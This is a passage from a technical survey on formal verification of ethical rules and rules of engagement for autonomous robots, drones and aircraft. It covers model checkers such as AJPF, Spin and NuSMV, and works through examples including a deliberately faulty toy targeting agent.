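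A veto makes sense for most weapons because holding fire is nearly always possible. An aircraft with a failing engine, however, has to land somewhere, and every available place may break some rule. For such cases, Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a ranking of principles for an uncrewed aircraft that puts avoiding harm to people first, then animals, then the aircraft itself, then property. If the only choices are a field with people in it and an empty public road, the aircraft lands on the road, where it risks only property. If the choices are the road and a field with overhead power lines, the ranking gives no reason to prefer either, because both put property at risk. An armed robot that escorts a merchant ship through pirate waters is in some ways closer to this aircraft than to the drone over the village, since holding fire may also lead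 to deaths.

### Mission orders for naval robots

The Naval Postgraduate School group has worked on orders for unmanned vehicles since the 1990s. According to its web page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the project aims to give commanders confidence that distant robots will carry out their orders and do nothing that those orders forbid. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by Raytheon's missile division, describes how the group came to prefer simple logic. Its first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, used human-style reasoning in the programming language Prolog. This worked at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could in general prove such mission control correct. For the next vehicle, Aries, they used a finite set of states and checked every possible outcome to show that the missions were correctly programmed.

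An order in this style is a series of phases. In one example from the 2013 paper, the vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets a second vehicle and returns. Each phase ends in success or failure, and the order specifies what comes next in either case. If the search of area A fails, the vehicle skips the sample and goes on to area B. This mission has only 18 possible sequences from start to finish, so a person can try them all by answering "yes" or "no" for the vehicle at a keyboard. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same group, adds a third result. A phase can return "constraint" when completing it would be unethical, when time has run out or when the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded.

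Trying every sequence does not guarantee that the program matches the English. When the group added ethical checks to the example in 2013, one constraint was that the vehicle should go to goal 4 if an ethical search of area A is impossible. A commander who had read only the English would have expected it to meet the second vehicle, which is goal 4 in the printed orders. In the printed test run, however, the program goes to area B, which is goal 3. The numbers may come from an older version of the mission.

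The Mission Execution Ontology is meant to catch a different kind of error. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and their relations, which software can reason about with description logic. This one links missions, goals, intended outcomes and constraints to vehicles and their features. Before launch, software checks that the order is well formed and that its values have the right types. The program Protégé then checks for contradictions, and analysts run queries that are supposed to establish whether the mission meets all its prerequisites and constraints and complies with the ROE. The mission then runs in a simulator before a human commander, who must be able to understand the whole order, approves it and becomes accountable for it.

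The 2020 report applies the method to four "canonical missions" of increasing difficulty:

| Mission | The robot's task | Left to human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find the sailor and stay close until rescue | Order the robot away if it interferes, or steer it by hand |
| Lifeboat tracking | Find and follow a lifeboat far from the ship | Monitor, communicate and coordinate the rescue |
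| Pirate boats | Overtake pirates who are attacking a merchant ship, warn them and, if necessary, fight them | Control the escalation, confirm who is friend or foe, order lethal force |
| Hospital ship decoy | Patrol around a naval force while an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals | Confirm the identification, permit lethal force |

Brutzman and colleagues describe two versions of the hospital ship mission. In one, a swarm of robots reacts directly to the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, the orders require identification and human permission before any use of lethal force. Without that permission, the robots hold their fire and search for whoever is behind the signals. The rule that protects the patients, fire → authorised, is an easy one, and the hard part, telling a hospital ship from a warship, is left to a person. This is probably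 the right choice, but the robots may be out of contact, and the 2020 report also allows supervisors to give authorisation in advance and store it in the robot's memory. If the commander had done that before the false signals began, the hospital ship's safety would depend on the robots' own identification. Caution can also be dangerous. Brutzman and colleagues note that the ROE hindered the crew of the USS Cole in responding to the small boat that suicide bombers used to attack it in Yemen in 2000.

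The method was unfinished in 2020. The group had run the sailor mission interactively in simulation, and the report calls for demonstrations of all the missions. The vocabulary also needed work, because "SampleEnvironment", a command for taking samples, had to double as the command for scanning the sea for vessels.

### Rules with "unless" in a care robot

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, a more recent way to write exceptions, come from civilian robotics. They have the form "if this, then do that, unless …, in which case …", with as many exceptions as the drafters need. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine such rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Separate software evaluates the rules while the robot works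 and overrides its planned tasks when a rule requires something else.

One rule covers a patient who is not exercising. By default the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot offers encouragement.
2. If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks on its screen how to go on.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

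In the formal version, each exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also apply. If a patient completes every repetition and is now in pain, the exception about missed repetitions doesn't apply, so the software never checks for pain and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and hold that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe physical problems. But many readers would take the English version to mean that pain overrides everything above it.

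The same format would be dangerous in ROE. An example is the rule "if the target is an enemy soldier, attack, unless he is wounded, in which case hold fire, unless he has surrendered, in which case hold fire and report". Under the nested reading, the surrender exception applies only to wounded soldiers, so an unwounded soldier who has surrendered is still a target.

To assess the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts separately. They asked whether each rule was correct and effective, whether it matched the ethical principles and labels attached to it, and whether any rules were missing. The experts generally approved of the rules, and their comments led to changes. One suggested a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. Another rule now has the robot ask for permission to keep the door open when a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm. The experts disagreed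 over whether the rule on consent to sharing medical data protects the patient's autonomy or merely states a legal requirement. All four were academics in or near computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, and a nurse might have asked about the patient in pain sooner than they did.

The team also ran 750 test cases with random values for the conditions. The software chose the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The testers derived the expected actions from the same formal reading of the rules and simulated what the robot perceived. The tests are good evidence that the program follows the formulas, but only the interviews addressed whether the formulas are the right ones.

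### Orders as legal clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would give machine-readable orders legal force. A military planner drafts a mission order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with programmable clauses. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice it requires. Once an officer approves the plan, it becomes a legal instrument, bound to the registered robot and signed cryptographically. Before the robot acts, a component called the legal interlock tests the act against the clauses and allows it, denies it or refers it to a named person. For some kinds of engagement, the clauses can require separate approvals, for instance from a commander and a legal officer.

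The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A chip inside the drone checks four clauses, because the radio link will probably drop, and a server checks two more against the drone's records once contact returns. While the drone is out of contact, its authority lapses at limits the plan sets in advance. These are again zone, time and authorisation rules.

Blycha and colleagues describe ROE as clauses in some detail but leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They have not yet provided a formal specification of how the interlock produces its verdicts, which any proof would need. Pairing each paragraph with its formal clause would help a lawyer compare the two, which matters because the drone, like Arkin's governor, follows only the formal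 version.

### A correct program for the wrong rule

A model checker can determine whether a program satisfies a formula. Dennis and Fisher use an example from their own work to show why proving the program correct leaves open whether the formula means what the law means.

Programmers set up a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and burning lights a value of −1, since lights use electricity. In a fire at night, the house could switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave, for a total value of 9. But the residents needed the lights to see their way out. The lights, a bad effect, were therefore the means to the residents' safety, so the house did not evacuate them.

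The program had applied its rules correctly, so a proof of that would have succeeded. Asking the residents to approve the rules beforehand might not have helped either, because each line is reasonable and the problem appears only when someone works out what they imply together. The example as printed has a second fault, because it lists burning lights as an *intended* effect of switching them on, and the formal doctrine also forbids intending anything with a negative value. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which removes the obstacle.

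A proof relates one formal object to another, so it cannot show that a formula matches Additional Protocol I, which is written in ordinary language. Lawyers and programmers could formalise more of the treaty and prove that the ROE formulas stay within that formal version. This would be worth doing, but it would not prove that the formal version matches the treaty itself.

Dennis and Fisher instead recommend checking the rules against specific scenarios in which people already know the right answer, such as that the house evacuates whenever there is a fire, by day or by night. A military lawyer could write similar requirements for a weapon, such as that the drone never attacks a soldier who has surrendered, whatever else is true. A model checker testing the nested rule about wounded and surrendering soldiers against this requirement would immediately find the case of the unwounded prisoner.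 But the lawyer has to think of the prisoner first, and people may still disagree about how to fix the rule, as the developers of the smart home's reasoning system did at first about theirs.

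## How a model checker examines a rule-following agent

Once a lawyer has stated what the drone must never do and a programmer has written its decision layer, a model checker searches for a run of the program that breaks the requirement. Much of the research on checking decision layers uses BDI agents, which are programs written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the statements the program currently stores about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Plans specify what to do in which circumstances. In the village mission, a statement such as "the vehicle is near a medical facility" would be a belief, and the rule that allows force would be a plan.

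### From program to proof or counterexample

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, describe a method that in practice goes roughly like this:

1. A programmer writes the agent as beliefs, goals and plans.
2. Engineers list every perception that can reach the agent. For a satellite, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, took the list from the code that turns sensor readings into beliefs such as "thruster x is broken".
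3. The engineers replace the sensors with a small stand-in program. Whenever the agent asks for perceptions, the stand-in picks a combination at random. The checker intercepts each random choice and follows every possible outcome in turn, so the result does not depend on luck.
4. The checker compares every run with the formula.
5. If a run breaks the formula, the checker outputs that run as a counterexample. A completed search with no counterexample is a proof, but only for the program with that stand-in.

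A search can also run out of time or memory. Humphrey and Muñoz point out in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* that it is then unknown whether the system meets the requirement.

For step 4, checkers commonly build an automaton, a small machine with finitely many states, that accepts only runs that *break* the requirement, as Fisher and Dennis explain in *Verifiable Autonomy*. The checker advances this automaton in step with the program, and any run the automaton accepts is a counterexample. A requirement that begins with "always" fails at a particular moment, but one that begins with "eventually" fails if a run ends, or goes on forever, without the required event, so the checker also has to look for loops that the program could repeat endlessly.

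### The tools for BDI agents

Researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Durham built a set of tools for this purpose in a project called *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages* (MCAPL). The programmer writes the agent in a language called Gwendolen, which Dennis and Farwer developed to test the software underneath it. A Gwendolen plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

A plan's trigger is an event, such as a new goal or belief. Its guard lists what the agent must and must not believe for the plan to apply, and its body lists what the agent then does.

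Underneath Gwendolen is the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a collection of Java classes that can run programs in Gwendolen and several other BDI languages. The checker itself is an extended version of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Java PathFinder has its own version of the virtual machine, the software that executes Java. This version records each choice in a run, so that it can go back and try the alternatives. The extended version, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), can also check formulas about what an agent believes and wants. It adds five operators to the usual "always", "eventually" and "until":

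| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f (belief) | f is among the agent's stored beliefs or follows from them |
| G f (goal) | the agent has the goal f |
| I f (intention) | the agent has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
| A f (action) | the last action that changed the environment was f |
| P f (percept) | f is true in the environment, which is usually a simulated one |

Dennis, Fisher and Webster note in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that a temporal operator cannot go inside the belief operator B. An engineer therefore cannot directly write "the agent believes that the truck will eventually be near the clinic", and would have to invent a predicate such as "truck_heading_for_clinic" and treat it as another belief.

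### A toy agent with six inputs

The following agent is a toy made for this reference. It is not a model of Arkin's prototype or of any real weapon, and its fault is deliberate. It has six true-or-false inputs: combatant, surrendered, in_zone, near_medical, civilian_near and authorised. In each cycle the agent receives all six, updates its beliefs and carries out one of these plans:

1. If it has no permission yet, and all six inputs are favourable, it records that it has permission. (Favourable means that combatant, in_zone and authorised are true and the other three are false.)
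2. If it has permission but has not selected a munition, it selects one and records that.
3. If it has permission and has selected a munition, it fires, and the run ends.

If no plan applies, the agent waits for the next cycle. The requirement is that always, if it fires, it believes at that moment that the target is a combatant and has not surrendered:

always (A fire → (B combatant ∧ ¬B surrendered))

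There are 64 possible combinations of inputs in one cycle and 64³ = 262,144 possible sequences over three. The checker goes through them and finds, among others, this run:

| Cycle | combatant | surrendered | Other four inputs | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | favourable | records permission |
| 2 | true | false | favourable | selects a munition |
| 3 | true | true | favourable | fires |

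The soldier surrenders after the agent has permission but before it releases the munition. The permission was correct in cycle 1. In cycle 3 the agent has the belief that the soldier has surrendered, but plan 3 never refers to that belief.

Whether ordinary testing would find this fault depends on how the inputs are chosen. The agent fires in 4,096 of the 262,144 sequences, since only one combination in cycle 1 leads to permission and any combination will do in the next two cycles. In 3,072 of those, it fires although the target has surrendered or is not a combatant. A test with completely random inputs would therefore trigger the fault about once in 85 runs, but a tester who writes scenes by hand and gives each person a fixed status for the whole scene would never trigger it.

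In Gwendolen, plan 3 looks roughly like this, where "+!engage" is the goal that triggers it and "~B" means "does not believe":

+!engage : {B permitted, B munition_selected} ← fire

The obvious repair is to add the missing beliefs to the guard:

+!engage : {B permitted, B munition_selected, B combatant, ~B surrendered} ← fire

When the engineer runs the check again, it finds no violation. The repaired agent fires in 1,024 of the three-cycle sequences, each time with the right beliefs about the target. In 960 of these, at least one other input is unfavourable when the agent fires. For example, a civilian may have walked up, or the operator may have withdrawn authority. The formula did not include civilians or authority, so the proof does not cover them. If the engineer adds a formula for each of the other inputs, the checker finds new counterexamples, and the natural remedy is to repeat all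 six conditions in plan 3.

That leaves 64 sequences in which the agent fires. In half of them, it perceives a surrender in cycle 2, no longer perceives it in cycle 3, and fires. The soldier may have lowered his hands for a moment, or the classifier may have changed its output. This satisfies the requirement, which is only about beliefs at the moment of firing. A lawyer who wants a surrender to protect the soldier from then on needs a different formula:

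always (B surrendered → always ¬A fire)

The agent would then have to remember that it had once perceived a surrender.

A more complex agent could run into trouble over the difference between not believing that someone has surrendered and believing that he has not. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, note that the AIL distinguishes the two. The toy agent receives a value for every input, so the two are equivalent for it. But if a real drone's surrender detector failed and delivered nothing, "~B surrendered" would be true and the guard would let the drone fire. A guard that required the drone to believe that the target has not surrendered would be safer.

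A refers to the *last* action, so "A fire" stays true until the agent does something else. The toy agent's run ends when it fires. But if the run continued, and the target surrendered a moment after a lawful shot that missed, the formula would become false and the checker would report a violation. The fault would then be in the formula. Humphrey and Muñoz note that a counterexample can come from the specification, the model or the design itself, so somebody has to read each one to find its source.

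### Why the number of states grows

Checking every sequence of inputs soon becomes infeasible. Over ten cycles, the toy agent has 64¹⁰ possible sequences, more than a billion billion. But before it fires, the original toy agent can be in only 192 states: 64 combinations of inputs multiplied by three stages (no permission, permission, munition selected). If two runs reach the same state, everything that can happen afterwards is also the same, so the checker needs to explore that state only once. Java PathFinder compares states for this reason, according to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), a paper on checking agents that work in organisations. The checker can therefore cover runs of any length, so the proof for the repaired agent is not limited to three cycles.

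But each additional true-or-false input doubles the number of states, and a counter for zero to four remaining munitions multiplies it by up to five. Two toy drones with separate inputs have 192 × 192 = 36,864 joint states before either fires. For Dennis and colleagues' satellite, AJPF needed 33 states and 10 seconds when no thruster could fail. When any of three thrusters could break, checking a slightly different formula took 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes.

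Engineers contain this growth through abstraction, which means leaving out details that should not affect the result. The most important abstraction is already built into the decision layer, where near_medical has only two values, while a distance to the clinic in whole metres could have thousands. In the satellite project, the navigation software generated a name for each flight plan. The agent only passed that name on, so Dennis and colleagues replaced all possible names with the single word "plan". Engineers can also check one agent at a time, treat messages from the others as inputs, and combine the results by ordinary logical proof. This avoids multiplying the states of all the agents together, but the engineers must state any assumption about the radio link, such as that every message arrives.

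### What an abstraction can hide

Some abstractions allow more than can really happen. Dennis and colleagues checked an agent for a car's cruise control and proved, among other things, that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. This formula has the same shape as the toy requirement. In their check, the stand-in could report that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. For an "always" requirement, such extra cases can cause false alarms but cannot hide a fault. Some may even be possible, since a broken sensor could send contradictory signals.

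An abstraction that leaves out something real is more dangerous. To limit the search when checking the satellite, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time, and let perceptions change only when the agent acted on its environment. They state this simplification openly, and it is reasonable if the agent reasons much faster than the satellite moves. For the toy agent, though, it would hide the fault. Recording permission and selecting a munition change only the agent's own beliefs, so the six inputs would keep the same values until it fired, leaving only 64 runs. The agent would fire in just one of them, at a combatant who has not surrendered, and the check would wrongly report that the faulty program meets the requirement.

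A search that is too shallow can also miss a violation. The toy agent needs at least three cycles to fire, so a search that stops after two finds nothing wrong. In the AIL, the people who write an agent language's interpreter choose the points in the reasoning cycle at which the checker receives a new state, and the checker could miss a violation that begins and ends between two of those points.

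Engineers may also forget an input. The toy agent has no input for "wounded", so no run contains a wounded soldier, and the checker gives no warning. Dennis and colleagues selected the inputs by hand and wanted to automate much of that work so that nobody would overlook one. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2020) calls the difference between the environment that engineers model at design time and the real one the "reality gap". He thinks choosing the right level of abstraction takes about as much skill as writing good tests. That seems right, and it means that an "exhaustive" search covers only the model that someone has chosen.

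### Checking a model or checking the program

In traditional model checking, an engineer first describes the system in the checker's own language. Humphrey and Muñoz did this for parts of NASA's ICAROUS, software for unmanned aircraft. They rewrote the relevant functions from C++, Python and Cython into Promela, the language of a checker called Spin. They kept the names similar, which makes the two versions easier to compare. They also fixed the length of the flight plan at six and let the aircraft take one to three time steps to reach each waypoint, instead of calculating its position.

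A proof about such a model applies to the real program only if the two behave alike in every relevant respect. Suppose the toy agent's design document says the agent checks all its conditions before it fires. An engineer who built the model from that document would probably include the check in plan 3, and the model would pass, but the actual program would still shoot the soldier who surrenders in cycle 3.

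AJPF avoids this problem by executing the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends Gwendolen and AJPF because the checker examines the code that the agent will run in operation, and does so beforehand, so the check does not slow the agent down. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses both tools for the part of an inspection robot that makes its high-level decisions.

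The link to the real weapon is still incomplete. The sensors are a stand-in, and the result also relies on the interpreter and on AJPF's own code. Dennis, Fisher and Webster concede that there is less assurance that AJPF handles temporal logic correctly than that Spin does, since Spin has had decades of development. They also note that a language's standard interpreter is often faster and more up to date than the AIL version. An army that checked its agent with the AIL interpreter and flew it with the standard one would lose part of the advantage of checking the program directly.

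### How long the checks take

Checking the program is slow because the computer has to execute a lot of Java to get from one state to the next. Fisher and Dennis say AJPF takes minutes or hours, while checkers that work on a model, such as Spin or NuSMV, take seconds.

Dennis, Fisher and Webster combined the two by having AJPF explore the program once and write out the resulting states and transitions as a model for another checker, such as Spin. They tried this on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites, using six increasingly complicated formulas. For the first, AJPF alone took 11 minutes and 20 seconds, and AJPF with Spin took one second longer. For the fifth, both methods took about 22 minutes. The sixth was too complicated for AJPF alone, which crashed, but the combined method finished in 22 and a half minutes. Spin never took more than 24 seconds, so nearly all the combined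 method's time went into generating the model.

Exporting the model therefore saves hardly any time on a single formula but a lot on several. By these figures, checking the first five formulas one after another in AJPF takes about 80 minutes, while generating one model with all the necessary beliefs and giving it to Spin five times should take about 23 minutes. Checking several formulas is the more relevant case for weapons, since ROE contain many separate prohibitions.

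Dennis and colleagues also exported models to PRISM, a checker that calculates the probability that a run satisfies a formula, which AJPF cannot do. They tested five versions of an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft, the largest with 408 states. AJPF took 1 to 19 seconds to generate each model, and PRISM took 1.3 seconds to check it.

The choice of checker can matter much more than this. Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, compared five checkers on the rules of a drone that inspects pylons. The complete rules depend on 16 variables with 221,184 possible combinations of values. They also made a small version with 64 combinations, as many as the toy agent has in one cycle. Each checker had 20 minutes per requirement, and these are the times for proving one:

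| Checker | How it searches | 64 combinations | 221,184 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | state by state | 1.6 to 31 s | no proof |
| Spin | state by state | 0.5 s for one requirement, no proof for two | no proof |
| TLC | state by state | 1.1 to 1.4 s | no proof |
| Alloy | up to a fixed number of steps | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 1 to 4 s |
| NuSMV | sets of states at once | about 0.01 s | 0.02 to 0.6 s |

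NuSMV succeeds because it performs symbolic model checking, in which a single expression can represent a large set of states. For the toy agent, the expression "a munition is selected, and the target has surrendered or is not a combatant" describes all 48 states from which the faulty plan 3 breaks the requirement. A symbolic checker can handle these states together, while Spin would visit them one at a time. Alloy searches for counterexamples only up to a set length, 50 steps in this comparison. If the shortest counterexample has 51 steps, Alloy misses it, so its result is weaker than NuSMV's.

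Dinh and Holvoet warn against generalising from one drone, and they do not claim to have written the best possible model for each checker. They did not test AJPF, but it also goes through states one by one, so it would probably have struggled with the complete rules. The drone's rules were essentially a large table, which other software could compress into short formulas before the check. The decision layer over the village is also little more than a table of conditions, so a symbolic checker may well suit it better than AJPF does, as long as the translation is automatic and somebody has checked the translator.

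The AJPF timings come from laptops of the early 2010s, and the same checks would run faster today. But if checking time grows in proportion to the number of states, a computer ten times as fast could handle only about three more true-or-false inputs in the same time.

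## What has been verified in rule-following aircraft and robots

Civil aviation is a convenient place to try these methods because pilots already follow written rules. Britain's Rules of the Air do for pilots roughly what ROE do for soldiers. They are about 15,000 words long. Formalising all of them would be impractical, according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), partly because some passages can be read in several ways, so researchers have checked a selection.

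### Three Rules of the Air

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, chose three rules for an unmanned aircraft:

1. When two aircraft approach each other head-on and might collide, each turns right.
2. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
3. An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

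They chose the first two partly because the rules can conflict, since an aircraft near an aerodrome may meet another one head-on. Their formula for the second rule resolves the conflict:

always ((changing_heading ∧ near_aerodrome ∧ ¬told_otherwise ∧ ¬object_approaching) → ¬direction_right)

The quoted rule does not include the condition "¬object_approaching". Adding it required deciding that avoiding a collision comes first, much as Arkin had to decide that prohibitions outrank obligations.

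The aircraft's decision layer, the Executive, receives alerts from a sensor unit and a navigation program, and permissions from air traffic control. In the model, the alerts arrive at arbitrary moments and the controller may grant or refuse permission. Spin proved all three formulas in milliseconds. The team then wrote a similar agent in Gwendolen, with 36 plans, and used AJPF to prove versions of the formulas about what the agent believes. (As printed, the agent's taxi formula contains a stray "not", which would forbid the aircraft to taxi *with* permission.)

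The team tested the method by planting a fault in the agent. Near an aerodrome, the agent started turning right to avoid a collision and then turned left to navigate. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first rule. The demonstration is fair, but it is weak evidence that AJPF would find faults nobody planted.

Next, the team deliberately made the agent break the first rule. If an oncoming aircraft dips its left wing, its pilot is probably about to turn left, and an aircraft that turned right would head into its path. The new agent turns left instead, as a sensible human pilot would. This violates the original formula, so the team replaced it with three, for an oncoming pilot who intends to go left, who intends to go right, or whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. Still, the team changed the requirement to fit the program, and an army could also get a successful proof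 by relaxing a prohibition to fit its drone.

These proofs assume a perfect sensor. Webster and colleagues also modelled a sensor that detects an oncoming aircraft 95% of the time, and used PRISM to calculate the probability that the Executive would obey the first rule throughout a run. The result was 86.7%, which is lower than 95% presumably because a run can contain several encounters and the aircraft has to react to every one. The chance of detecting every oncoming aircraft is about 90% for two encounters and about 86% for three.

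### Twenty-three properties and a fault in the fuel beliefs

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended this work to a simulated aircraft that flies whole missions, from parking ramp to parking ramp. They checked its Executive against 23 properties. Eight come from the Rules of the Air and fifteen from "airmanship", the unwritten good practice that experts described to them in interviews. These are some of them:

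| Requirement in English | What the formula requires |
|---|---|
| Take all possible measures to avoid a collision | If the agent believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes it is in its "emergency avoid" phase |
| Do not taxi without permission | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |
| Pay attention to air traffic control | The agent believes, again and again, that it has polled the air traffic control subsystem |
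| Check the fuel before taxiing | When the agent orders a taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level |
| Re-plan a route affected by an airspace closure | If the agent believes there is a closure notice, it eventually believes it has started a diversion |

The formulas are much weaker than the English rules. An agent that polled air traffic control and ignored every instruction would satisfy the third. The first has no deadline, so it would permit an avoiding manoeuvre that began too late. Webster and colleagues also use the first formula for the rule about turning right and for a general ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft. They consider it adequate for this design, in which the Executive can respond to a possible collision only by changing phase. They also assume that the sensors are accurate, that the route planner finds a safe route and that the flight controls follow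 it. "All possible measures" resembles the duty in IHL to take all feasible precautions, and the translation works here only because the designers gave the agent a single measure to take.

One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the team applied it to other aircraft as well. Their first formula only required the agent to react to an alert. To check the distance, they needed a model with positions, headings and speeds. In this model, an intruder flies straight at the aircraft at the same constant altitude. The aircraft detects it at a range of up to 20,000 feet, turns right, and resumes its course when the intruder is out of range. The checker varied the detection range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft never came within 500 feet of the intruder.

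The team compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. After the team gave the modelled aircraft a realistic turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the distance in the model fell to 929 feet, and a second check again found no violation. The modelled and simulated distances were both legal, but the model overestimated the separation both times. The comparison also covered only the longest sensor range, where the safety margin is presumably largest.

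Adding realism to a model can make a check less thorough. If a crude model represents "intruder ahead" as a single true-or-false input, the checker tests the agent with both values. In a realistic model, the simulated intruder may never approach head-on, so the checker never tests how the agent reacts to one that does. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

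The most useful discovery was a fault that nobody had planted. One property requires the Executive to eventually delete any belief about a fuel level, because an agent with both an old belief and a new one might approve a route for which it has too little fuel. AJPF reported a violation after less than six minutes. In the counterexample, the aircraft finished its mission parked at Sumburgh airport with an old fuel level still stored. The Executive received fuel updates at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. The programmers added the missing deletion, and a new check, which took almost two hours, found no error.

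Simulated flights had missed this fault because the aircraft always had enough fuel. Finding it is therefore better evidence for model checking than finding the planted fault. A drone that kept an old belief about a target alongside a new one could make the same kind of mistake. But AJPF found the fault only because someone had thought to write a requirement about deleting beliefs.

### Ranking plans when every plan breaks a rule

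Sometimes no available plan satisfies every rule. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an aircraft agent built for this situation in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen. The agent uses its ordinary plans, which the designers assume are ethical, as long as they work. If they fail or run out, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people".

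Each concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a worse violation. To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank and works down until it finds one where the plans have different numbers of violations. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is the more ethical. For example, an aircraft that is low on fuel has three places to land:

| Landing place | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
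|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The field with people is the worst choice because landing there involves a violation at rank 5. The worst violation at each of the other two places is at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has one at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road. The road and the field with power lines tied under the coarser ranking in Dennis and Fisher's later paper. The agent does not consider how likely or how serious a violation is. It treats a small risk of bruising one person as equal to the near-certain death of ten, and one violation at rank 5 as worse than any number at rank 4.

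Dennis and colleagues wrote agents for three emergencies and verified the agent for one of them, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, and also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaking the 500-foot rule (rank 2). The agent turns left, and if that fails too, it returns to base.

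The researchers let the intruder appear or disappear at any time and proved four formulas, one for each concern. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. Together, the formulas mean that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates something at least as bad. The researchers summarise this as the agent acting unethically only if its other options are even less ethical, though the formulas also hold if the other options are equally bad.

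The four formulas are slightly weaker than this summary. If turning left has failed, a faulty agent could choose the emergency landing before trying to return to base, and all four formulas would still hold because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Yet the return to base ranks higher. Dennis and colleagues note that further formulas of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

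The theorem is also limited to the plans available to the agent. The researchers wrote the planner's options by hand for each emergency, so the theorem would still hold if they had overlooked a safe route. It would also hold if the planner had labelled a dangerous plan as harmless. In the journal version of this work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) therefore say that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

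The program for one of the unverified emergencies shows why it is useful to write the requirement separately from the program. An aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can veer left into the runway lights, veer right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as worst, at 4, and damaging the aircraft itself as mildest, at 1. The printed program reverses these ranks. Under the paper's definition, an agent with the printed ranks would drive into the manned aircraft. This is probably a misprint, but a check of the four formulas, written from the English ranking, would have caught it.

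### A robot, two "humans" and a hole

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verified a different kind of governor, called a consequence engine. It simulates each action open to a robot, predicts what will happen to everyone nearby and removes all but the most ethical actions. Winfield and others had designed it earlier and suggested scoring outcomes, for instance 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole.

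In the 2015 version, the engine adds up the scores for humans under each action and keeps the actions with the lowest total. From these, it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot. If several are left, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. Suppose action A leads to a human falling into a hole (10 for the human), B makes the robot bump into a human (4 each for the human and the robot), and C drops the robot into the hole (0 for the human, 10 for the robot). The engine chooses C, because the robot's safety matters only when actions are equally good for humans. Dennis and colleagues admit that this is too crude, since a robot might reasonably come a little too close to someone to avoid its own destruction.

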